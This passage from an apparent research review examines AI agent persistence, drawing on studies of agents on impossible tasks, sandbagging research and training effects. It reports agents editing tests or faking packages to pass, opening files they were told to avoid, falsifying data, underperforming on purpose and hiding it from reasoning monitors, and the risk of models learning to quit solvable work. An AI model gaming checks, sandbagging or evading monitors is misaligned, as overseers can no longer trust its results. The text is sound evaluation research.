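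| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Pro | 19.8% | 91.6% | −30.6% |

On Verified, the monitor let nearly all failing runs continue. On Pro, it stopped far more of GPT-5.6 Luna's failing runs, but also 40 of the 144 runs that would have succeeded. Someone who needs as many solved tasks as possible might therefore choose not to use the monitor.

A stronger monitor isn't necessarily more cost-effective. Claude Opus 5 predicted Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures on Verified with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any other monitor achieved in any setting, but running it was so expensive that it raised the cost per solved task by 35%.

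### Hard tasks and failing runs

A monitor can score well without detecting problems in a run, because it may only distinguish hard tasks from easy ones. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give an example in which an agent tried two software repairs ten times each. It succeeded nine times on the first repair and once on the second. A predictor that uses only each repair's failure rate gets an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Among runs of the same repair it gets 0.50, because it gives all ten the same score.

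In comparisons between runs by the same model on the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55. In simulations with a fixed token budget, stopping runs early became worthwhile only at scores of about 0.84 to 0.93. The signal was stronger late in a run and for weaker agents. Better agents may be harder to stop in time because their failures look more like their successes.

Liang and colleagues tested each agent once per task, so their monitor's score may partly reflect the difficulty of the task rather than how the particular run is going. If so, the monitor could still save money by stopping work on tasks that usually fail, but it would be better suited to choosing which tasks to attempt than to detecting when an attempt has gone wrong.

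The same doubt applies to a method that reads a model's internal activity. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, trained simple probes on three small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) as they played a crafting game and shopped in a simulated store. After the first round, the probes predicted failure at least as well as signals from visible behaviour did two or three rounds later. In the best case, using the probes to stop runs early saved 60% of the tokens, with a target of keeping 90% of the successes. But the scores pooled runs of different tasks, so the probes may have detected which tasks were hard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that similar probes were weak early in a run when the task was held constant.

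Work from a stopped run can be reused. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) cites an analysis in which 55% of failed coding runs had stayed close to an approach known to work. Its method stops a run that seems likely to fail and starts another that can reuse the earlier edits. For web research, Li and colleagues let the agent finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was low and told it that its previous answer was probably wrong. This gave more correct answers than interrupting the agent partway through to reconsider, with a similar number of steps.

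## What models do when a task is impossible

An agent should stop working on an impossible task, whereas it is hard to say whether one that failed at a solvable task should have kept going. When the task is impossible, even a very capable agent can only report the problem, keep working until its budget runs out, or cheat. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking.

Ability still matters a little. An agent has to notice that the task is impossible, and some ways of cheating take skill.

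### Coding tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) turns programming benchmarks into impossible tasks. Each original task has a written description of what the program should do and a set of tests that check it. The researchers had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, the model changes one expected answer to a wrong one, so a test that required f(2) = 4 might now require f(2) = 5. In the "conflicting" version, it keeps the original test and adds a second that contradicts it, so f(2) has to equal both 4 and 5.

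Each version contained 349 repairs to real software and 103 shorter programming puzzles. The researchers removed any repair task that the benchmark's own solution or an unchanged program could still pass. Agents could read and edit the test files, submit several times, and see which tests had failed. The researchers instructed them not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. An agent that passed had therefore broken its instructions.

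On the one-off software repairs, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 48%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that detected the faulty test and returned the answer needed to pass it. On the one-off puzzles, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that stronger models generally cheat more, although Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than Sonnet 3.7, which was older and less capable. The scoring also favours their conclusion, because a run counts as cheating only if every test passes. An agent that rigs the faulty test but can't repair the rest of the software isn't counted as cheating. This may be why measured cheating rates were higher on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard ones. Some of the 24% of repairs where GPT-5 didn't pass may also have been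 failed attempts to cheat, so we can't assume that it reported the problem in all of them.

### Instructions and a way to stop

Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. On the conflicting puzzles, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time when the prompt only told them to follow the description and leave the tests alone. When it also told them to stop and explain any flawed test, the rates fell to 1% for GPT-5 and 33% for o3. The wording mattered less on the conflicting software repairs, where GPT-5 cheated in 66% of tasks with a looser prompt and 54% with the strict one.

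Letting models submit several times raised their average success rate on the original software repairs from 80% to 83%, but also raised their cheating rate on the conflicting ones from 33% to 38%.

Hiding the tests from agents cut cheating on the conflicting repairs to nearly zero, but it also lowered success on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues also tried telling agents to submit a fixed phrase if they found an error in the task. The harness then ended the run and flagged it for a human. GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The strict prompt had already told agents to stop, but the harness kept reporting failed tests and prompting them to continue. This may explain some of GPT-5's apparent refusal to give up.

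*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026) found that newer models also need both a rule against faking and a way out of the task. The agents had to set up software that required a package they could not legitimately obtain. With no rule against it, Qwen3.5-Plus made a fake package in all 16 runs. When the prompt forbade this and told the agent to report the problem, 15 of 24 runs still ended with a fake package, 5 ended with an honest report and 4 reached the step limit.

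Matter then built a simpler harness with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report. Neither Qwen3.5-Plus nor GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in any of 16 runs. In one of the two older harnesses, the same rule and way to stop worked only after Matter replaced a prompt that heavily emphasized passing tests.

### Results for models of 2026

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) applied the idea of *ImpossibleBench* to 20 small Python tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the description. The instructions told the agent to follow the description and not to change the test file, but also said the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model made 120 runs.

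| Model | Runs with cheating | Cheating runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. In 97% of the runs in which the other models cheated, their reasoning showed that they had recognised the conflict, so they usually knew that an honest pass was impossible.

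None of the seven models cheated in the 280 runs where the instructions included one more sentence, which stated that the description took priority and that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. The agent reported the conflict in 279 of these runs. All seven models could therefore stop honestly, but they differed in what they did when the instructions didn't specify whether the description or the tests took priority. "Cheating" may be a harsh word for what Kimi K3 did, since it usually told the user about the faulty test and what it had done to pass it.

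Telling agents that they had already failed repeatedly and been criticised for it seemed to make them cheat more. Among the three models from the study's original plan that cheated (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro), the cheating rate was 68% without pressure, 86% after this message and 67% after a threat of shutdown. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing the data. Their preregistered test, which pooled the two kinds of pressure, was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

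Claude models seem to have come to cheat less on impossible tasks over several generations. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6.

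Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an obviously impossible task leaves an agent unsure what the user wants, so it may try to repair a task it thinks is broken. They instead use tasks that are very hard but look possible, such as proving an open conjecture or designing a protein, and the files contain a clue to an answer that the agent isn't supposed to use. Overall cheating scores for nine agents ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

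In one run, Claude Opus 5 had seven protein designs rejected and then searched for a colleague's work. It wrote that it shouldn't look at the file, then opened it in the next step. A less persistent agent might have stopped after the rejections and reported that it had no acceptable design.

*CheatBench* also reports that, on matched tasks, the older GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheated less often than the newer GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The older models found fewer of the clues, which is partly a matter of ability, but they also acted less often on the ones they found. This supports the view that newer models go further when honest work fails. But Claude Opus 5.5, which is also new, had the lowest cheating score of all, so cheating doesn't have to rise with capability.

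### Noticing that a tool is missing

Coding tests give agents a chance to cheat. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test of whether agents stop when a task is impossible. They had three strong models complete tasks such as booking changes and chains of software requests, then removed the tools all three used. Human reviewers agreed that 94.7% of a sample of 283 tasks became impossible. Before starting each task, the agents had to judge whether it was feasible and reply with a stop signal if it wasn't.

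GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of the 1,036 impossible tasks, averaged over four sources, and the small Qwen3.5-9B on 73.9%. Size had no consistent effect. The largest Qwen3.5 model had the lowest rate in its family, at 44.7%, but the 27-billion-parameter model had a lower rate than two larger ones. In the Llama 3.1 family, from 2024, the rate rose sharply between the 70-billion and 405-billion versions. The larger Llama tended to offer partial answers and alternatives rather than refuse. Cheng and colleagues conclude that training choices matter more than size.

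Reasoning also had mixed effects. It lowered the rate by 14.6 percentage points in two medium-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest, which tended to suggest outside services for the user to try.

When one model had to plan the task before another carried it out, the rate of wrongly continuing fell as low as 2.6%. The planner in that pair, Qwen3.5-122B, had wrongly continued 57.8% of the time when working alone. Listing the steps probably revealed that a tool was missing, but a planner that stops too readily would also get a low rate.

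Cheng and colleagues' table of correct completions is probably mislabelled, which makes it hard to judge how bad the wrong decisions were. The table shows models correctly completing hundreds of the impossible tasks, perhaps by remembering answers from training. But these counts match the total number of runs in which each model continued, which would mean that continuing always worked.

### OpenAI's accounts from summer 2026

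OpenAI saw similar persistence in its own systems. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when blocked, while a model trained for long tasks often kept trying. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) reported that agents in a security test rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other.

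The July comparison is the most direct statement from a developer that a newer model gives up less. But OpenAI had designed the new model to work alone for very long periods, so its training could have made it more persistent even if it had been no more capable.

The main model in the August test was an internal research model running with reduced safeguards, and the agents most involved used a very large amount of reasoning. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's harness and system prompt could make this kind of misconduct more than 100 times rarer. The persistence OpenAI saw in the test is therefore a poor guide to what a customer would see.

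An agent that solves its task stops and has no reason to ask for help, so unsolved tasks would dominate the discussion even if agents were equally tenacious on every task. This could help explain the 93% figure, even though unsolved tasks were only 22% of the total. Tasks that were never solved may still have been possible. Some agents also kept working futilely for days after they had the correct answer, because they mistakenly believed that the grader required more.

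### Rewarding models for stopping

As a remedy, OpenAI is making wider use of training graders that score how an agent worked as well as whether it finished. They reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

In September, OpenAI described a new test of whether a model goes beyond what it is allowed to do when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings. In *CheatBench*, Astra's cheating score was 47% overall, 0% in software engineering and 90% in mathematical research.

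The danger of such training is that a model may learn to quit tasks it could have solved. Suppose that a share q of the training tasks is broken and the agent can't tell which. An honest solution earns 1, a correct report that a task is broken earns s, and anything else earns 0. If the agent solves a sound task with probability p, it earns more on average by stopping whenever

qs > (1 − q)p

If 10% of tasks are broken and s is 1, the agent does better to stop whenever p is below 11%. The threshold rises to 28% if 22% of tasks are broken, which would be the share in OpenAI's security test if all 198 unsolved tasks were impossible. The agent would then learn to abandon even sound tasks that it could solve a quarter of the time. Lowering s reduces this loss but also weakens the reward for honest reports.

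An agent that can tell broken tasks from hard ones avoids most of this trade-off, and a more capable model may do so too. But the grader also has to distinguish them. If developers label a task as impossible because no model has solved it, they may train the next model to give up on a task it could have solved.

The experiments so far changed prompts and harnesses rather than training models to stop, so they give only indirect evidence about this risk. The option to exit in *ImpossibleBench* did little harm to work on solvable tasks. With Matter's remedy in place, the two older harnesses still set up a complete version of the software in every graded run, though the test covered only one small project. But Zhang and colleagues' enforced stopping rule halved one model's success rate when a broken search tool was about to recover.

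In Cheng and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were the best of the nine models at stopping on impossible tasks, but they completed only 51% and 50% of the original, solvable tasks, compared with 57% to 60% for the other seven. They may have been worse at the work, or they may have declined some tasks they could have finished.

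## Deliberate underperformance

Researchers worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, mainly in safety tests. Developers test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, and add safeguards if it scores high enough. If a model deliberately scored low, developers could release it with too few safeguards.

A model that is sandbagging scores lower on particular tests when the consequences of doing well give it a reason to do badly, and its score recovers when that reason is gone. A model that lacks the ability does badly either way. Low effort, like the laziness that users complained about in GPT-4, can lower results even when the score has no consequences.

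Refusals also lower scores, but evaluators can see them and correct for them. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about the practical knowledge needed to create biological threats. The model scored 63%, below the experts' 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. That works out to 38 correct answers, 16 refused or deliberately incomplete ones, and 6 wrong ones. If the model had answered those 16 questions wrongly, OpenAI would have had no obvious reason to adjust the score.

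Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used a strict test to separate sandbagging from inability. They trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. A model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, with statistical significance over 100 samples. The password couldn't contain help with the task, so the model must already have had the extra ability.

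It is harder to prove that a model really can't do something. Taylor and colleagues knew of no reliable way to verify that a model had lost an ability, so they required the honest models in their study to stay within five points of their original scores.

### Experiments from 2024

Van der Weij and colleagues (2024) showed that models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could underperform selectively when told to. The researchers used a system prompt to instruct the models to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming, the models then gave wrong answers to questions they readily answered under control instructions. They still did well on harmless tests. Van der Weij and colleagues also trained models to hide chosen abilities unless the prompt contained a password.

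Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models a reason to score low instead of ordering them to. The prompt gave the model the goal of advancing human progress through mathematical research. The model also learned it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and o1 did worse with this information than without it. In some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

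A model that obeys an order to answer wrongly is only following instructions. Apollo's result is more worrying because the models had to work out that a high score would get in the way of their goal. But Apollo supplied both the goal and the threat, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would underperform deliberately for reasons of its own.

Prompts also affect how much a model underperforms. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier work for relying on a single handwritten prompt per model. Its researchers searched for prompts that would make models more aware of being tested, and these prompts increased underperformance even though nobody had trained the models to deceive. The search shows how strongly a prompt can affect a model, but not how often a model would deliberately underperform in ordinary use.

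### Can evaluators recognise a sandbagging model?

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at UK AISI, ran a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, three honest and two that deliberately underperformed, known as sandbaggers. Both sandbaggers were versions of Llama 3.3 70B that the team had trained to imitate the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. One did badly on a wide range of tests, and the other only on simulated hacking tasks. The second team had to identify the sandbaggers without knowing how the first team had made any of the models.

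One question listed furniture and musical instruments and asked how many were instruments. The sandbagging model correctly answered 11 when given the password, but miscounted and answered 8 without it. The weaker model it was imitating miscounted in a similar way and answered 6. Someone who saw only the wrong answer would reasonably conclude that the sandbagging model was bad at counting.

The second team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two after it was allowed to train them. At first it also suspected all three honest models and recommended releasing only the model that sandbagged most widely.

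The most useful method was training a model on a single correct example of the test. This restored the full performance of both sandbaggers, though the second team ran out of time to try it on the hacking tasks during the contest. But the training sometimes improved honest models too, perhaps because the example showed them what the test required. A score that recovers after training is therefore weaker evidence of sandbagging than one that recovers with a password.

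Honest models can also have uneven abilities. Llama 3.1 8B won or drew 97% of its tic-tac-toe games against a perfect opponent, more than some much larger models did. An evaluator who expected larger models to do better at everything could mistake their weaker play for sandbagging.

The contest used models that researchers had trained to underperform, so the models didn't have to decide whether to do so. A model that reasons about holding back might be easier to catch, because evaluators could read its reasoning, or harder if it changed its behaviour to avoid detection. The final contest also included only two sandbaggers, both built from the same model, so its results can't provide a reliable detection rate.

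### Ability and inclination

A model needs some skill to hit a chosen score, because it has to know many of the right answers, keep track of how many to miss, and make believable mistakes. A clumsy attempt can be obvious. On 100 questions with four options each, a model that guesses at random gets 25 right on average and has less than a 1% chance of getting fewer than 15. A score that low suggests the model knows the answers and is avoiding them.

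Small models don't seem able to choose wrong answers on purpose. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B chose option E or F for 58% of its answers when told to underperform.

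The newest models have much finer control over how much they underperform. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra to do badly on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% for both. They gave about a fifth fewer correct answers but still did far better than guessing. On 50 programming tasks, only Astra underperformed when told to.

OpenAI also tested how well the models could control their written reasoning, for example by avoiding certain words. This matters because evaluators often look for signs of sandbagging in that reasoning. The table includes the results for reasoning of about 1,000 tokens. The last row comes from Apollo, which gave the models a simulated research task about AI model welfare and checked whether they falsified data without being told to.

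| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions, told to do badly | 84.8% → 68.9% | 84.8% → 68.9% |
| Programming tasks, told to do badly | No sandbagging | Sandbagging |
| Followed instructions about its reasoning | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Falsified research data without being told to | 36% of 100 runs | 0.17% of 10,000 runs |

Astra was therefore better able to underperform and hide it, but much less inclined to falsify data. In both behaviours, though they differ, a model deliberately does worse work than it could. Astra's behaviour also depended on the consequences, as it falsified nothing in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the welfare of AI models.

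This comparison covers only two models from one developer, and Astra may have behaved better because it recognised the test. At the second-highest reasoning effort, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% of Apollo's samples, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Apollo had no access to Sol's reasoning. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's real inclinations.

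The number of sandbagged answers also depends on how researchers count them. When OpenAI checked whether monitors could detect sandbagging, it counted every question that a model answered correctly under normal conditions and wrongly when told to do badly. A model that answers a question correctly 80% of the time would meet this definition by chance in 16% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.2), even without trying to sandbag. *Propensities Please* (2026) counts a wrong answer only if a second model reads the transcript, including the reasoning, and judges the error deliberate. This excludes honest mistakes but would miss a model that sandbags without mentioning it.

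### Sandbagging without instructions or special training

There is little evidence that current models deliberately underperform on their own. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its internal monitoring of Claude Opus 5 had found no cases, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported the same in September. According to OpenAI, UK AISI found no unprompted sabotage when Astra worked on AI safety research in a simulated company.

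Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, is less confident. Transformer, a publication about AI, quoted him as "very worried" that Astra was sandbagging on safety tasks it didn't like. His suspicion is informed, but it isn't a measurement of how often Astra sandbags.

The value of a clean monitoring report depends on how often the monitor would catch sandbagging. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a sandbagger. If the monitor would catch a sandbagger 90% of the time, a clean report lowers the chance to about 1%. If the monitor would catch one only 5% of the time, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

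In OpenAI's tests, Astra didn't hide its sandbagging when told only that a monitor would read its reasoning, but when told to avoid detection, it usually succeeded. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if it tried to sandbag covertly. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as one of the most capable models it has tested at controlling its reasoning and completing hidden side tasks, and considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. One limitation listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

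Newer models also have more opportunity to sandbag, because they are better at recognising tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its models' internal activity. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let this affect a choice. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that recognises a test might try harder, behave more carefully or hold back.

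Hidden underperformance could also arise by accident. Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge may only teach the model to conceal it. Training a model not to refuse could likewise teach it to give poor answers instead of refusing openly. In either case, the score would underestimate the model's ability even though the model did not plan to deceive anyone.

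### How sandbagging distorts measures of persistence

A sandbagging model has to give wrong answers on a multiple-choice test. On a long task, an agent can underperform without writing anything false by stopping early or leaving a promising approach untried, which looks the same as giving up from the outside.

If a model deliberately underperforms on a whole task but not on its parts, its ability-adjusted goal-directedness score falls, but the score alone doesn't show why. If it also underperforms deliberately on the parts, the score comes out too high and may not reflect the underperformance at all. Cutting corners on the parts also inflates the score.

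A model that could complete the earlier five-part task 77% of the time might deliberately lower its success rate on each part from 95% to 80%, both in the separate tests and during the full task. The completion rate predicted from the separate tests would then be 33%, matching the model's actual rate. If random choices would never succeed, the model would get a perfect goal-directedness score of 1. Its true score would be about 0.42, because it achieves 33% out of a possible 77%.

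Sandbagging could also create a false link between capability and persistence. Suppose two models are equally capable and persistent on ordinary work, but one sandbags whenever it recognises a test. In tests, that model will seem less capable and will also stop sooner. A researcher comparing them would wrongly conclude that the more capable model persists longer. If the model sandbagged only on capability tests, it would instead seem unusually persistent for a weak model.

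Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train models on correct examples of a test to remove possible sandbagging before measuring ability. This works less well for measuring persistence, because examples of finished work may also teach a model to keep going. Researchers could use the trained copy to estimate what the model can do and the original to measure how long it persists.

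## How training, prompts and agent software change persistence

Training, prompts and agent software can all change how long a model persists. If these effects are strong, two models may differ in persistence because of how developers trained or set them up, rather than because one is more capable.

### How rewards shape stopping

In a common version of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task several times and a grader scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, including the choice to stop. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that a language model ends its own answer by producing an end marker, whereas in older uses of reinforcement learning the environment usually ends the run.

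Suppose a model's first solution fails in all eight of its runs on a task. It stops there in four runs and tries again in the other four, succeeding once. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.125. The successful run is 0.875 above that average, and each of the other seven is 0.125 below it. These differences add up to +0.5 for the runs that continued and -0.5 for the runs that stopped, so training makes the model more likely to try again.

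If all eight runs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the task. With rewards for final success, the model therefore learns to persist on tasks it can sometimes solve but never learns to stop on the others. It may then carry the habit of trying again over to tasks it can't solve.

A penalty for length can reverse this. If each run that tries again loses 0.3 for its extra length, the four runs that tried again average −0.05. Giving up earns 0, so training now favours it. Training favours giving up whenever the chance of success is smaller than the penalty, which is most likely on hard tasks. If the developer penalises only successful runs, trying again earns 0.175 on average, and training still favours it.

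*Learning When to Stop* (2025) applies a penalty of this kind only to correct answers, to avoid discouraging effort on hard problems. The model could still learn to shorten its reasoning so much that it becomes less accurate, so the researchers reward longer reasoning when too few of its answers to a question are correct. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) weakens the penalty on correct answers to hard problems. If the penalty is proportional to the model's success rate on a problem, a problem it solves 10% of the time carries an eighth of the penalty of a problem it solves 80% of the time.

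Developers can also set a length limit and give no reward to any answer that exceeds it. *DLER* (2025) found that this penalty biased training towards short, easy problems, because answers to many other problems earned no reward. The answers settled at about 2,000 tokens even though the limit was 4,000. A model can therefore learn to stop well before it reaches the limit.

Penalties for delay have a similar effect when an agent can get credit for partial work. Suppose success is worth 1 now and loses 5% of its value with each further step. After 20 steps, it is worth 0.36. If the agent needs those 20 steps to succeed but could stop now and collect 0.2, it should continue only if its chance of success is above 56%.

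Rewards can also encourage a model to answer before it has the information it needs. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) adds a reward for abstaining when that information is missing, much as OpenAI now rewards models for stopping safely.

### What training changed in two small models

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The models played a game about crossing a frozen lake, wrote programs, called software functions and queried databases. Each task had a maximum of 10 to 70 turns, and the researchers also tested the models with fewer turns. They told the models how many turns remained, and counted a task as solved if at least one of eight runs succeeded.

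The table shows results for the study's main training method, averaged over the four kinds of task. "Full-budget" training always allowed the maximum number of turns. "Mixed-budget" training set a random turn limit for each task, between 10% and 100% of the maximum, and gave no reward to runs that didn't finish within the limit.

| Model and training | A quarter of the turns | Half of the turns | All turns |
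|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, before training | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| 4 billion, full-budget | 21% | 38% | 52% |
| 4 billion, mixed-budget | 28% | 44% | 53% |
| 8 billion, before training | 28% | 40% | 48% |
| 8 billion, full-budget | 24% | 45% | 60% |
| 8 billion, mixed-budget | 32% | 51% | 61% |

Full-budget training helped a lot when the models had all their turns, but slightly hurt when they had only a quarter of them. To find out why, Zhu, Jin and colleagues put the smaller model in identical situations before and after training. The trained version chose the better next action in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of those in the lake game. When the researchers first inserted a mistake, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%. From there, the trained version finished 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version, and 51.3% of the lake game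 tasks, compared with 38.6%.

So the training mainly taught the model to recover from setbacks. The experiment didn't measure whether the trained model was more willing to continue, though an observer could easily interpret its recoveries as greater persistence.

Generous budgets may explain why individual actions didn't improve. Suppose one model succeeds on 50% of its attempts and another on 40%, a gap of 10 percentage points. With five attempts, their success rates are 97% and 92%, so being more skilled adds only half as much reward. Mixed-budget training restores some of the incentive to succeed early, and in the table it does so without making the models worse at long runs.

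### Instructions to keep going

Developers can also tell an agent not to stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1*, a guide from April 2025, recommends the instruction "please keep going until the user's query is completely resolved", along with reminders to use tools and to plan. Together, the three instructions raised GPT-4.1's score on OpenAI's internal version of a software repair benchmark by "close to 20%". The guide gives no separate figure for the instruction to keep going, though it reports that written planning raised the pass rate by 4%.

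Newer models have needed similar instructions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned that GPT-5.1 might end long tasks before completing them, and suggested prompting it to persist until the task was "fully handled end-to-end". The guide says this prompt fixes the problem but includes no measurements.

*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much extra work such instructions produce. Twelve open models did office tasks with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was instructions at the start, including "don't stop until it's fully done", and up to six automatic reminders when an agent stopped early. With pressure, the median number of tool calls per run rose from 22 to 41, and the median number of input tokens rose from 255,000 to 934,000. Some of this increase was almost inevitable, because each reminder restarted an agent that had decided to stop.

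The extra work had no legitimate use, because each task conflicted with a workplace rule. The agent could finish only by breaking the rule, and should have stopped and reported the problem. When the rule was in an internal document, the pressure raised the share of runs with a violation from 32.2% to 43.6%. In half of the cases where an agent broke a rule only under pressure, it did so before any reminder, so the opening instructions alone were enough to change what some agents did. The differences between models were much larger than the effect of pressure. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke the document rules in 1.0% of runs and gpt-oss-120b in 89.7%.

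Where more effort could help, the effect of prompting depends on the model. Encouragement led Gemini 2.0 Flash to build better towers in the block tasks. In *AutoLab*, instructions to keep improving a program were associated with higher scores for some models, but not for GPT-5.4.

### Taking away the option to stop

Agent software can prevent an agent from ending a run early, whereas the agent can ignore an instruction to continue. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tested this restriction on models from 2024 and early 2025. The agents had up to 12 hours to replicate each of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, and received partial credit for code, working experiments and matching results.

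In the standard harness, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often finished early, claiming either that it had replicated the whole paper or that it had met a problem it couldn't solve. The researchers then tested three models in a second harness, which removed the option to finish early and used prompts that encouraged the agent to work one piece at a time.

| Model | Could stop early | Couldn't stop early |
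|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change put o1 ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Sonnet had less to gain because it hadn't often stopped early, and Starace and colleagues think the new prompts suited OpenAI's models better. They suspect Sonnet might have stayed ahead if they had removed only the option to stop. Because they also changed the prompts, we can't tell how much of o1's improvement came from working longer.

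o1's higher score probably didn't come from many hours of extra work. Having 36 hours instead of 12 raised its score by only 1.6 points, to 26.0%. On four papers also given to people with doctoral training in machine learning, o1's score mostly levelled off after the first hour. The people started more slowly but overtook it after about 24 hours.

### Remembering what is already done

An agent that has to find 100 items needs to know which ones it has already found. If it forgets, it may spend its budget finding the same ones again, or think it has finished when it hasn't. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates this problem from the decision to stop. Its benchmark, PushBench, includes 36 tasks in which an agent searches software projects for 10, 25, 50 or 100 files or other items that meet a description. A separate program checks each submission, and the agent succeeds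 only if it reaches the requested number within its step limit.

The researchers ran three models in two agent frameworks with several kinds of control. One control only blocked the agent from stopping early. Another blocked early stops and also recorded which items the agent had submitted and which search pages it had seen, so it could filter out duplicates and move repeated searches on to new pages. A third gave the agent a general memory of its past actions but left it free to stop. The table shows the success rates with LangGraph, one of the two frameworks.

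| Model | Free to stop | Early stops blocked | General memory | Progress tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8% | 3% | 6% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17% | 22% | 72% | 78% |

Across both frameworks, agents whose progress was tracked succeeded on 69% to 78% of tasks. Blocking early stops helped much less, because an agent that can't stop may only repeat itself. In the basic LangGraph setup, GPT-4.1 mini never stopped early. It used up its budget in 92% of runs, and roughly nine in ten of its submissions were duplicates.

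Memory can make an agent look more persistent without making it more determined. GPT-5.4 stopped early in 58% of runs without memory and 28% with general memory, although the harness still allowed it to stop at any time. With memory, it could see what it had done and where to search next. The same memory didn't help GPT-4.1 mini, which began to stop early in 58% of runs.

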